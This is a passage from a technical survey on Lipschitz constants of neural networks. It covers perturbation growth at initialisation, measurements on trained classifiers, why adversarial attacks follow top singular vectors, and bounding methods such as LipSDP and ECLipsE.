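The same factor also determines how error signals grow or shrink during training. Backpropagation multiplies them by the transposes of the same matrices, so their squared length changes by a factor of about $\chi$ per layer. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that differences between inputs to an ordered network fade over a depth of about $-1/\ln\chi$ layers, which is 9.5 layers for $\chi = 0.9$ and 99.5 for $\chi = 0.99$. When they trained networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training worked only if the depth was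 not much greater than this scale. A very deep plain network must therefore start close to $\chi = 1$, where random perturbations neither grow nor shrink much.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the boundary. It adds a new random perturbation at every layer, so the activations diverge even for two copies of the same input.

### The worst direction at one input

Setting $\chi = 1$ fixes only the average of the squared singular values. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the whole distribution of the Jacobian's singular values for wide random networks with as many inputs as units per layer. For ReLU networks with weights of variance $2/n$, the squared singular values have mean 1 at every depth, but their variance is $2L$ after $L$ layers. As depth increases, more directions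 shrink almost to nothing and a few grow. The largest singular value is approximately

$$\sqrt{2eL} ,$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. The table compares it with the other growth factors. The entry 2.41 for one layer comes from their exact equation, since the approximation is meant for deep networks.

| Layers | Random direction | Worst direction at one input | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.41 | 2.83 |
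| 10 | 1 | 7.4 | 33,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 23 | $1.4 \times 10^{45}$ |

Even in one layer the worst direction falls short of the spectral norm, because half of the units are off.

When $\chi$ is not 1, the largest singular value is $\sqrt{2eL}\,\chi^{L/2}$. In the twenty-layer network with $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, even the worst small perturbation at a typical input shrinks to about a hundredth of its original length.

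The choice of random weights affects the product bound much more than it affects the growth. If each weight matrix is $\sqrt2$ times a random orthogonal matrix, $\chi$ is still 1 for ReLU units, but every spectral norm is 1.41 instead of the 2.83 for Gaussian weights, so the product bound for ten layers falls from 33,000 to 32. The equations of Pennington and colleagues give a largest singular value of 5.1 for this network, not much below the 7.4 for Gaussian weights.

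They also show that no choice of scale for Gaussian or orthogonal weights keeps all the singular values of a deep ReLU network near 1. Orthogonal weights can keep them near 1 with tanh-like units, if the pre-activations are small enough that most units stay on the steep part of the curve. In that case, random and worst-case perturbations grow by nearly the same factor.

### The worst input

The norm of the Jacobian at one input is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the network may be steeper at another input. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) and a later paper by Dirksen and colleagues bound the maximum of this norm over all inputs. Both papers study ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers of $N$ units and one output. The hidden weights have variance $2/N$ and the output weights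 have variance 1.

| Network | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, any biases (Geuchen and colleagues) | $\sqrt d/(4\sqrt2)$ | $C\sqrt d$ |
| $L$ hidden layers, symmetric biases (Geuchen and colleagues) | $\sqrt d/4$ | $C\,(3\sqrt2)^L\sqrt{\ln\frac{eN}{d+1}}\,\sqrt d$ |
| $L$ hidden layers, no biases (Dirksen and colleagues) | $c\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$ | $C\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$ |

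The bounds hold with high probability, and the papers do not specify the constants $c$ and $C$. "Symmetric" means that a bias is as likely to be positive as negative.

With one hidden layer, the constant depends on the number of inputs and hardly at all on the width. The lower bound comes from the fact that any ReLU network with one hidden layer, random or not, has a Lipschitz constant of at least half of $\|W_2W_1\|$. Very far along the input direction that $W_2W_1$ stretches most, every unit whose pre-activation increases in that direction is on, and every unit whose pre-activation decreases is off. Very far in the opposite direction, the pattern is reversed. The two Jacobians, applied to this direction, add up to $W_2W_1$ applied to it, so at least one of them must stretch it by half of $\|W_2W_1\|$ or more. The earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has a Lipschitz constant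 of exactly half of $\|W_2W_1\|$, so the bound can't be improved in general. No such bound holds with two hidden layers, because one layer can switch the next off completely.

For deep networks, the upper bound of Geuchen and colleagues depends on the number of activation patterns. Once the hidden layers are fixed, the random output weights make the slope in any given direction a Gaussian variable, and the maximum of $M$ such variables grows only as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. A network with $d$ inputs can produce at most about $(eN/(d+1))^{L(d+1)}$ patterns, so the maximum contributes a factor that grows with width only as the square root of a logarithm. If all $2^{NL}$ possible patterns occurred, the factor would be about $\sqrt{NL}$.

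The bound is still exponential in depth, because the proof bounds growth across the hidden layers by the product of their spectral norms. Dirksen and colleagues show that this exponential factor is unnecessary in very wide networks without biases. They track how many units switch on or off between nearby inputs, and find that these inputs share most of their activation pattern and so have similar gradients.

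Their result implies that, with these weights, a random perturbation typically changes the output by about the perturbation's own length. The gradient at a typical input has length about $\sqrt d$, and the steepest gradient anywhere is of order $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$. For 784 input dimensions and ten hidden layers, these three growth factors are 1, 28 and roughly 51, up to the unspecified constants. So growth in these networks depends far more on the perturbation's direction than on the input. With ten billion units per layer, the product bound would be about 1.6 billion, in part because the length of the output weight vector grows as $\sqrt N$.

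The width of ten billion comes from the theorem's requirement that $N$ be at least a constant times $dL^6\ln(eL)$. For 784 inputs and ten layers, that expression is about 2.6 billion. Nobody trains networks that wide, so the theorem describes an idealised limit. The factor $\sqrt d$ depends on how the weights are scaled. Geuchen and colleagues note that all their bounds shrink by a factor of $\sqrt d$ with the usual initialisation, which gives the first layer larger weights and the last layer smaller ones. The ratio of growth in the worst direction to growth in a random one does not change.

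The growth factor depends much more on the input if we measure the perturbation in the $\ell^1$ norm, where the worst small change alters a single pixel. At a typical input, the growth factor is then the largest entry of the gradient, which is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln d}$, or 3.7 for 784 pixels. The maximum over all inputs is again of order $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$. The proof fixes a direction in advance, which can be a single pixel, and shows that at some input the network is about as sensitive to changes in that direction as it is to changes in any direction at any input.

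### Trained image classifiers

Training makes weights depend on each other and on the data, so these calculations no longer apply and the growth has to be measured. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured it in AlexNet and GoogLeNet, image classifiers from 2012 and 2014. They treated the output of the last convolutional layer as the network's output. For AlexNet, they computed the Jacobian's spectral norm at 500 photographs from ImageNet. For both networks, they also took a million random pairs of photographs and divided the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs.

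| Quantity | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 2,510 | $9.67 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Largest Jacobian norm, 500 images | 1.44 | not reported |
| Largest ratio, a million pairs | 0.0073 | 0.048 |
| Largest ratio with ReLUs removed | 0.091 | 1,100 |

At each of the 500 photographs, a small perturbation in the worst direction grows by a factor of at most 1.44, about 1,700 times less than the product bound allows. Zou and colleagues consider 1.44 a nearly tight estimate of the Lipschitz constant because photographs from a single class gave a similar range of values and images of pure noise gave much smaller ones. But neither test searches for inputs where perturbations grow more, so 1.44 is only a lower bound and the true constant could be much larger.

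The difference between two photographs grows about 200 times less than the worst small perturbation. Part of the reason is that the most-stretched direction varies a lot from one photograph to the next. The size of the difference also matters. When Zou and colleagues moved away from an image along its top singular vector, the growth factor fell as the perturbation became larger, so the Jacobian norm describes only a small neighbourhood. Removing the ReLUs raised the largest pair ratio 12-fold in AlexNet and about 23,000-fold in GoogLeNet, so switched-off units account for much of the shrinkage, especially in the deeper network.

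A growth factor near 1 does not make AlexNet robust. For 50 images, Zou and colleagues lengthened a perturbation along the top singular vector until the predicted class changed. This took a length of around 1,000 with pixel values from 0 to 255, or about 2.5 brightness levels per pixel. Perturbations of this length in 1,000 random directions were mostly less effective. The top singular vector was still a good attack direction at this distance, even though the growth factor had dropped far below its value at the original image.

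*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) shows a barely visible adversarial perturbation growing into a large difference in the later layers of an image classifier. Its defence is a second network that cleans images before classification. Because of this growth, the second network is trained to reduce the difference in the classifier's top-level outputs instead of the difference in pixels.

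*Defensive Quantization* (2019) found the same growth in networks that round each unit's output to a few allowed values. The perturbation grows through the network, most of all in the deeper layers, until it pushes many values across a rounding boundary. Rounding can erase a perturbation while it is small, because most values still round to the same number, but after this growth rounding makes the networks easier to attack.

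Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants for attention in the language models BERT and GPT-2. These constants also describe how much a small perturbation grows in the worst direction at a particular input.

### Why attacks find the top singular vectors

Roth and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations align with the singular vectors of trained classifiers. As a check, they made the same comparison in an untrained random network and found no such alignment.

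Roth and colleagues explain the alignment in trained classifiers by showing that a common type of attack closely resembles power iteration. Suppose an attack tries to maximise the distance between the scores for the original and perturbed images. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change in the scores is $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, and backpropagating this change to the input gives $J^\top J\delta$. An attack that takes a very large step in this direction and then rescales the result to the allowed length performs one round of power iteration on the Jacobian. Repeating the step turns the perturbation towards the top singular vector. Roth and colleagues prove that the match is exact as long as the activation pattern does not change within the allowed distance.

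A one-step attack, such as the fast gradient sign method, corresponds to a single round of power iteration and may stop far from the top singular vector. This is one proposed explanation for why training a network on one-step attacks gives little protection against multi-step attacks.

The result is exact only for attacks that maximise the distance between scores, not for those that raise the classification loss.

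Roth and colleagues also added random noise to inputs and counted how many ReLU units stayed in the same state. Around test images, more units kept their state in an adversarially trained network than in a normally trained one, but the two networks did not differ around inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. Adversarial training can therefore greatly change how perturbations grow near real images while barely changing the network's behaviour elsewhere, which also counts towards the global Lipschitz constant.

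## Tighter bounds for a trained network

The product bound uses only one number from each layer, the spectral norm of its weight matrix. A tighter bound has to use more information, such as the directions in which each layer stretches its input, the fact that a ReLU's slope is never negative, or the set of activation patterns that inputs can produce. Using more of this information takes more computation, and computing the exact Lipschitz constant, which requires all of it, is NP-hard.

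### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux prove NP-hardness with networks that have one hidden ReLU layer and, in effect, a single output. Let $r_j$ be the row of $W_1$ that feeds hidden unit $j$, and let every outgoing weight be 1. The gradient of the output is then the sum of the rows whose units are on. If the rows are linearly independent, every on/off pattern occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any subset of the rows can give:

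$$L = \max_{\sigma \in \{0,1\}^n} \Big\| \sum_j \sigma_j r_j \Big\| = \max_{\sigma \in \{0,1\}^n} \sqrt{\sigma^\top W_1 W_1^\top \sigma} .$$

Maximising a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube is NP-hard. The proof turns any such problem with a full-rank matrix into a network of this kind, so a fast algorithm for Lipschitz constants would also solve these problems. Computing the constant is hard only when the network has many inputs as well as many units. With two inputs, $n$ units in one layer have at most about $n^2/2$ activation patterns, so a computer can list them all.

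Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for the $\ell^1$ and $\ell^\infty$ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of $d^{1-c}$ of the true constant, for any $c > 0$, where $d$ is the size of the network's description. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and uses networks that encode the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two joined by an edge. Every polynomial-time method is therefore very loose on some networks, though these need not resemble trained ones.

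### Rescaling the hidden units

The cheapest improvement is to choose a separate scale for each hidden unit. For any positive diagonal matrices $\Lambda_1, \ldots, \Lambda_{K-1}$,

$$L \le \|W_K \Lambda_{K-1}\|\;\|\Lambda_{K-1}^{-1} W_{K-1} \Lambda_{K-2}\| \cdots \|\Lambda_1^{-1} W_1\| .$$

For ReLU networks, this follows because rescaled weights can compute the same function. Kuang and colleagues give an argument that also covers tanh and any other activation whose slopes lie between $-1$ and 1. The Jacobian is a product of weight matrices with a diagonal matrix of slopes $D_k$ between each consecutive pair. Diagonal matrices commute, so $D_k = \Lambda_k D_k \Lambda_k^{-1}$, and we can multiply $\Lambda_k$ and $\Lambda_k^{-1}$ into the weight matrices on either side of $D_k$. This happens only in the derivation of the bound, so the network's own weights do not change. In effect, the bound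 measures the change in each hidden unit on its own scale, whereas the product bound uses one scale for all units in a layer, even if later layers barely respond to some of them.

In the example network, $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$ is the rescaling that lowered the bound from 13.42 to the exact 7.91.

For larger networks, Kuang and colleagues search for good scales with a standard quasi-Newton optimiser, optimising their logarithms so that the scales stay positive. On their digit classifier, this lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a semidefinite method described below, gave a tighter bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Since certified radii are inversely proportional to the bound, rescaling makes them 22% larger and ECLipsE makes them 50% larger. Kuang and colleagues also report that the gap between the two methods almost disappears in some other cases,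 such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser. Every choice of scales gives a valid bound as long as the norms are not underestimated, so it is safe to stop the search early.

Rescaling still allows for slopes of $-1$, which ReLU never has. Consider the one-input network

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) .$$

The product bound for $h$ is $\sqrt{13} \times \sqrt2 \approx 5.10$, and the best rescaling lowers this to $3 + 2 = 5$, the slope $h$ would have if the second unit had slope $-1$. But $h(x)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

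### Bounding neighbouring layers together

SeqLip, the refined bound of Scaman and Virmaux, keeps the alignment between neighbouring weight matrices. It writes each matrix as $W_k = U_k \Sigma_k V_k^\top$, where $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the singular vectors and $\Sigma_k$ the singular values. Each matrix between the first and the last has an activation layer on both sides, so the method gives each side the square root of $\Sigma_k$. The bound has one factor per activation layer:

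$$L \le \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \max_{\sigma}\, \big\| \tilde\Sigma_{k+1} V_{k+1}^\top\, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\, U_k \tilde\Sigma_k \big\| ,$$

where $\tilde\Sigma_k$ is $\Sigma_k$ for the first and last matrices and its square root for the others. Each maximum runs over all on/off patterns of one layer, whether or not any input produces them.

With a single hidden layer, the formula is the largest value of $\|W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,W_1\|$ over all patterns. It gives the exact value, 7.91, for the example network because all four patterns occur. For $h$ it gives 3, the slope with only the first unit on, but that pattern never occurs because the two units of $h$ always switch together.

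In deeper networks, SeqLip doesn't account for alignment across longer runs of matrices. The table shows its values for the two-input networks that Scaman and Virmaux trained, next to the product bound and the Lipschitz constant from their grid search.

| Weight matrices | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | SeqLip ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 10 |
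| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 20 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 144 |

Checking all $2^n$ patterns of a layer is feasible only up to about 20 units. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the worst pattern by gradient ascent, which may miss it and give a value that is too small. Where they could also compute the exact maximum, the error was at most 1%. The AlexNet figure of $5.45 \times 10^6$ comes from gradient ascent and uses only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, so it is an estimate and cannot support a certificate. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) leave SeqLip out of their comparisons because it does not give a true upper bound. That objection applies only to the gradient-ascent version, since checking every pattern does give a valid bound.

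### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab and colleagues use the sign of the activation's slope without checking patterns one by one. Take two inputs that differ by $\delta$. Let $a_j$ be the resulting change in the pre-activation of hidden unit $j$, and $b_j$ the change in its output. The product bound relies only on $b_j^2 \le a_j^2$. For a ReLU, $b_j$ also never has the opposite sign to $a_j$, and so

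$$b_j\,(a_j - b_j) \ge 0 .$$

For an activation with slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the constraint becomes $(b_j - \alpha a_j)(\beta a_j - b_j) \ge 0$.

The next step combines these constraints into a bound on the whole network. With one hidden layer, $a = W_1\delta$ and the output changes by $W_2 b$. Choose a weight $t_j \ge 0$ for each unit, and suppose that some number $\gamma$ satisfies

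$$\gamma\|\delta\|^2 - \|W_2 b\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_j t_j\, b_j\,(a_j - b_j)$$

for all vectors $\delta$ and $b$, including values of $b$ that the network cannot produce. For values that it can produce, the right-hand side is not negative, so $\|W_2 b\| \le \sqrt\gamma\,\|\delta\|$ and $\sqrt\gamma$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Both sides are quadratic in $\delta$ and $b$, so the condition is that a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues:

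$$\begin{pmatrix} \gamma I & -W_1^\top T \\ -T W_1 & 2T - W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad T = \mathrm{diag}(t_1, \ldots, t_n) .$$

The entries are linear in the unknowns $\gamma$ and $T$, so minimising $\gamma$ under this condition is a semidefinite program. Standard solvers find the global minimum of such a program to within a small tolerance. Fazlyab and colleagues call the method LipSDP.

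For $h$, the weights $T = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1.5)$ give $\gamma = 9$ and a bound of 3, compared with 5 from rescaling. For the example network, $T = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ gives a bound of 7.91, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. If its second matrix is instead the row $(1, -1)$, rescaling cannot lower the bound below 8.60, but $T = \mathrm{diag}(41/12,\, 1)$ gives $\gamma = 41$ and a bound of 6.40, which is also exact.

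With one hidden layer, LipSDP is never looser than rescaling. For scales $\Lambda$ with $\|W_2\Lambda\| = c$, the choice $T = c^2\Lambda^{-2}$ satisfies the matrix inequality with $\sqrt\gamma = c\,\|\Lambda^{-1}W_1\|$, which is the rescaled bound. A solution therefore always exists, since setting $\Lambda = I$ gives $T = \|W_2\|^2 I$ and the product bound. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses half this $T$ to argue that a solution exists, but that choice fails even for the one-unit network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

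Solvers stop at a tolerance, which was $10^{-9}$ in the ECLipsE calculation of Kuang and colleagues, so their output may violate the inequality slightly. A strict guarantee needs one more step. With $T$ fixed and $2T - W_2^\top W_2$ strictly positive definite, the smallest valid $\gamma$ is the largest eigenvalue of

$$W_1^\top T\,(2T - W_2^\top W_2)^{-1}\,T W_1 ,$$

and a method that approaches from above, such as Gram iteration, can bound it.

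### What LipSDP loses by ignoring biases

The matrix inequality does not contain the biases, because they cancel in $a = W_1\delta$ and the slope constraint holds wherever the two pre-activations lie on the activation curve. The bound $\sqrt\gamma$ must therefore hold for every choice of biases. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 10)$ has the same weights as $h$ and a slope of 3 between $x = 0$ and $x = 5$. No method that ignores biases can give a valid bound below 3 for these weights, even though the Lipschitz constant of $h$ is 1.

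The earlier network of 100 ReLU units with alternating outgoing weights has a Lipschitz constant of 0 with one choice of biases and 50 with another. LipSDP gives a bound of 50 for both, which is an overestimate in the first case. Kuang and colleagues point out that such overestimates can multiply from layer to layer.

### A correction to LipSDP

The original theorem of Fazlyab and colleagues also allows non-diagonal matrices $T$. It adds a term for every pair of hidden units, on the grounds that all units share the same activation function. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) show in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that these extra terms are invalid.

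The pair terms assume that the slope limits also apply to the difference between two units' changes. In the counterexample, one ReLU's pre-activation rises from $-1.5$ to 0, and its output stays at 0. Another ReLU's pre-activation rises from 0 to 1, and its output rises by 1. The first unit's pre-activation changes by 0.5 more than the second's, but its output changes by 1 less. The ratio of the output difference to the pre-activation difference is $-2$, which is outside the ReLU's slope range of 0 to 1.

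The error can make the bound meaningless. Pauli and colleagues built a network with two tanh units that approximates a cosine and whose steepest slope is about 0.93. With a pair term included, the matrix inequality holds for every positive $\gamma$, so the method would certify a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem holds if $T$ is restricted to diagonal matrices.

The correction removes LipSDP-Network, the most accurate of the three published variants. LipSDP-Neuron, which has one weight per unit, and LipSDP-Layer, which has one per layer, remain valid. For the example network, they give bounds of 7.91 and 9.69, respectively. Luo and colleagues still give the theorem with the original, uncorrected class of matrices in their 2026 review.

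### Carrying an ellipsoid through a deep network

For a network with several hidden layers, LipSDP adds up the slope constraints of all layers and solves for all the weights at once. Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one with a hidden layer of 3,000. They bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 units by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which also took about 12 minutes. The resulting bound doesn't account for the alignment between one piece and the next.

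Each slope constraint links a layer only to the one before it, so most blocks of the large matrix are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this sparsity to replace the large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The method has an adjustable sparsity parameter, but Xu and Sivaranjani point out that only a setting of 0 is valid, because the other settings rely on the faulty pair terms.

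ECLipsE goes through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that every possible change $e$ after layer $k-1$ satisfies $e^\top M_{k-1}\, e \le \|\delta\|^2$ for some positive definite matrix $M_{k-1}$. Such changes fill an ellipsoid, which starts as a ball with $M_0 = I$. If layer $k$ turns $e$ into $b$, the slope constraints with diagonal weights $\Lambda_k$ give the first inequality below, and completing the square gives the second:

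$$b^\top \Lambda_k b \;\le\; b^\top \Lambda_k W_k e \;\le\; e^\top M_{k-1}\, e + \tfrac14\, b^\top \Lambda_k W_k M_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top \Lambda_k b .$$

Moving the last term to the left shows that $b^\top M_k\, b \le \|\delta\|^2$, with

$$M_k = \Lambda_k - \tfrac14\, \Lambda_k W_k M_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top \Lambda_k .$$

After the last weight matrix, the bound is $\sqrt{\|W_K M_{K-1}^{-1} W_K^\top\|}$. The product bound follows the same procedure but uses balls instead of ellipsoids, so it does not account for which directions earlier layers stretched most.

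Xu and Sivaranjani prove that the large LipSDP inequality holds exactly when all the small ones do, so the decomposition does not loosen the bound. ECLipsE loosens it slightly because it chooses each $\Lambda_k$ without accounting for weight matrices beyond the next one, and a different choice might give a tighter bound for the whole network. Finding each $\Lambda_k$ requires solving a semidefinite program about the size of one layer.

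ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programs altogether by setting

$$\Lambda_k = \frac{2}{s_k} I, \qquad s_k = \|W_k M_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top\| .$$

For the example network, $s_1 = 45$ and ECLipsE-Fast gives a final bound of 10.3. ECLipsE reaches the exact 7.91, because with one hidden layer it solves the same problem as LipSDP. The formula also limits how much ECLipsE-Fast can improve on the product bound. No eigenvalue of $M_k$ exceeds $2/s_k$, so each activation layer lowers the bound by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$. A network with ten weight matrices has nine activation layers, so the total improvement is at most a factor of $2^{4.5} \approx 23$. The product bound for the ten-matrix network in the SeqLip table is 1,126 times the measured constant, so the ECLipsE-Fast bound would still be at least about 50 times that constant.

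According to Xu and Sivaranjani, the computation required for a network with $n$ hidden layers of $m$ units is proportional to $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, $nm^4$ for ECLipsE, and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. They tested the methods on random networks with 80 units per layer and a 15-minute limit. LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while the running times of ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast grew linearly with depth. Where the LipSDP methods finished, ECLipsE's bounds were very close to LipSDP-Neuron's, and ECLipsE-Fast's were very close to LipSDP-Layer's. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth.

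Width remains the main obstacle. With 50 layers, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit at 300 units per layer, while ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds at 1,000 units. On digit classifiers with three layers and up to 400 units per layer, all these methods gave similar bounds, so ECLipsE-Fast lost little tightness. Another accelerated method, LipDiff, ran on all the 50-layer networks in one test but returned bounds 10,000 to a million times larger than the product bound.

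Convolutional layers are harder for these methods. Writing out a convolutional layer's full matrix lets them treat it as a dense layer, but a layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image then has 65,536 units. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that methods based on LipSDP still scale much less well than the product bound.

### Local bounds

Near a particular input, many units cannot switch between on and off. A local method first finds a range for each pre-activation over the region of interest. If a ReLU's range does not include zero, its slope is fixed at 0 or 1, and only the remaining units are uncertain. The ranges depend on the biases, so local methods use information that LipSDP does not. For example, both units of $h$ are on between $x = 1$ and $x = 5$, and the bound falls from 3 to the exact value of 1.

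In the example network with $(1, -1)$ as its second matrix, inputs within distance $r$ of $(1, 1)$ give pre-activations within $3 \pm 3r$ and $9 \pm 6.40r$. If $r$ is below 1, both units stay on and the local constant is 5.10. If $r$ is between 1 and about 1.41, the first unit can switch off, which raises the constant to the global value of 6.40.

In deeper networks, methods differ in how they combine the uncertain units. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, computes a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the Jacobian and carries these limits from layer to layer. The method is fast but misses cancellations. Suppose an uncertain unit with slope $\sigma$ contributes $\sigma$ to one entry and $-\sigma$ to another, and a later layer adds the two. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate ranges, 0 to 1 and $-1$ to 0, gives a range from $-1$ to 1. RecurJac tightens the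 limits by working recursively through the layers. Linear bound propagation, which Shi and colleagues applied to local Lipschitz constants in 2022, preserves some cancellations by using linear functions as limits instead of fixed numbers.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combine local ranges with the ellipsoid method. When the calculation reaches layer $k$, the matrix $M_{k-1}$ already gives a Lipschitz bound for each pre-activation in that layer, namely the square root of the matching diagonal entry of $W_k M_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top$. The range is the pre-activation's value at the centre of the ball, plus or minus $r$ times this bound. Each unit then gets its own slope limits $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, which enter the slope constraints for that layer. For example, a tanh unit whose pre-activation stays between 1 and 2 has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42. (The paper's formula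 for the largest tanh slope is correct only if the range excludes zero. If the range includes zero, the largest slope is 1.)

Narrower slope limits provably never worsen the best bound from the full semidefinite program. In experiments, the local bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the ball shrank. Individual slope limits also allow activations that the original ECLipsE cannot handle, such as leaky ReLU, whose smallest slope is above zero.

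A local bound $L_r$ for a ball of radius $r$ certifies perturbations up to the smaller of $r$ and $m/(\sqrt2\,L_r)$, where $m$ is the margin. Too small an $r$ limits the certified radius directly, while too large an $r$ brings $L_r$ back towards the global bound. Bounding the difference between two scores works better than bounding the whole score vector. In the original example network at $(1, 1)$, the difference has a local Lipschitz constant of 5.39 for any $r$ below 1. With a margin of 3, this certifies a radius of $3/5.39 \approx 0.56$, which is the exact distance at which the prediction changes. The product bound certified only 0.158.

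On large regions most units become uncertain, and Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation then gives little information. For small enough regions, polynomial-time methods can approximate the local Lipschitz constant to any desired accuracy.

### Exact methods

Exact methods also rule out activation patterns that no input in the region produces. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP algorithm does this with a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. One such variable represents whether each uncertain ReLU is active. Linear constraints link these variables to the signs of the pre-activations and express the chain rule, so each candidate Jacobian comes with an input that produces it. The solver then maximises the norm of the Jacobian. The method is exact for the $\ell^1$ and $\ell^\infty$ norms, which linear constraints can express, while the Euclidean norm needs quadratic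 constraints.

Branch-and-bound methods such as LipBaB (2021) divide the problem into cases. For $h$, both units are on when $x > 0$, which gives a slope of 1, and both are off when $x < 0$, which gives a slope of 0, so the exact constant is 1. In general, the algorithm computes an upper bound for each case and discards any case whose bound is below a slope already found in another. It splits the remaining cases further until the upper and lower bounds meet.

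With $k$ uncertain units there can be $2^k$ cases. Discarding cases early often avoids checking most of them, but the worst-case running time is still exponential. Exact computation is practical for networks with a few tens of units per layer, or for regions so small that few units can switch. Kuang and colleagues also cite October 2026 work by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that runs a semidefinite program inside an exponential-time search to reduce some of the looseness that is unavoidable with the program alone.

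The table compares the methods. The sizes are the largest in the experiments described here, and the times depend on the hardware. "Digit classifier" means the network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Largest network | Measured tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | Upper bound | One norm per layer | AlexNet and larger | 26.78 on the digit classifier |
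| Rescaling | Upper bound | Repeated norm computations, 31 s | Digit classifier | 21.94 on the digit classifier |
| SeqLip, all patterns | Upper bound | $2^n$ patterns for a layer of $n$ units | About 20 units per layer | 3.3 to 144 times the grid-search value |
| SeqLip, gradient ascent | Estimate only | Repeated norm computations | AlexNet | 6.6 times below the product bound |
| LipSDP-Neuron | Upper bound | Proportional to $n^4m^4$ for $n$ layers of $m$ units | 3,000 units, or 50,000 in pieces | Exact on the two-unit example |
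| ECLipsE | Upper bound | Proportional to $nm^4$ | 100 layers of 160 units | 17.88 on the digit classifier |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Upper bound | Proportional to $nm^3$ | 50 layers of 1,000 units | At most $\sqrt2$ per activation layer below the product bound |
| Local bounds | Upper bound inside the region | Linear in depth for ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Ten layers (RecurJac) | Close to the Jacobian norm in small regions |
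| Mixed-integer, branch-and-bound | Exact if run to the end | Exponential in the number of uncertain units | A few tens of units per layer | Exact |

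## Training networks whose bound is small or tight

The methods of the previous section work with fixed weights. Training can instead make the product bound small, or bring it close to the network's true Lipschitz constant. Scaling down all the scores makes the bound smaller but no tighter, and it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the certified radii don't change. Certifying larger perturbations requires larger margins relative to the bound.

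### Penalising the spectral norm, or dividing by it

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{average loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k \|W_k\|^2 .$$

If $W$ has top left singular vector $u_1$ and top right singular vector $v_1$, differentiating $\tfrac12\|W\|^2$ with respect to the weights gives the matrix $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$. Apart from the effect of the loss, a training step of size $\eta$ therefore multiplies the largest singular value by $1 - \eta\lambda$ and leaves the others unchanged. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, shrinks all the singular values. With $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, the spectral penalty changes the singular values of $W_1$ from 6.71 and 2.24 to 6.04 and 2.24, and weight decay changes them to 6.04 and 2.01. Weights change only slightly at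 each step, so one round of power iteration per step, starting from the previous $v$, is enough to track the top singular vectors.

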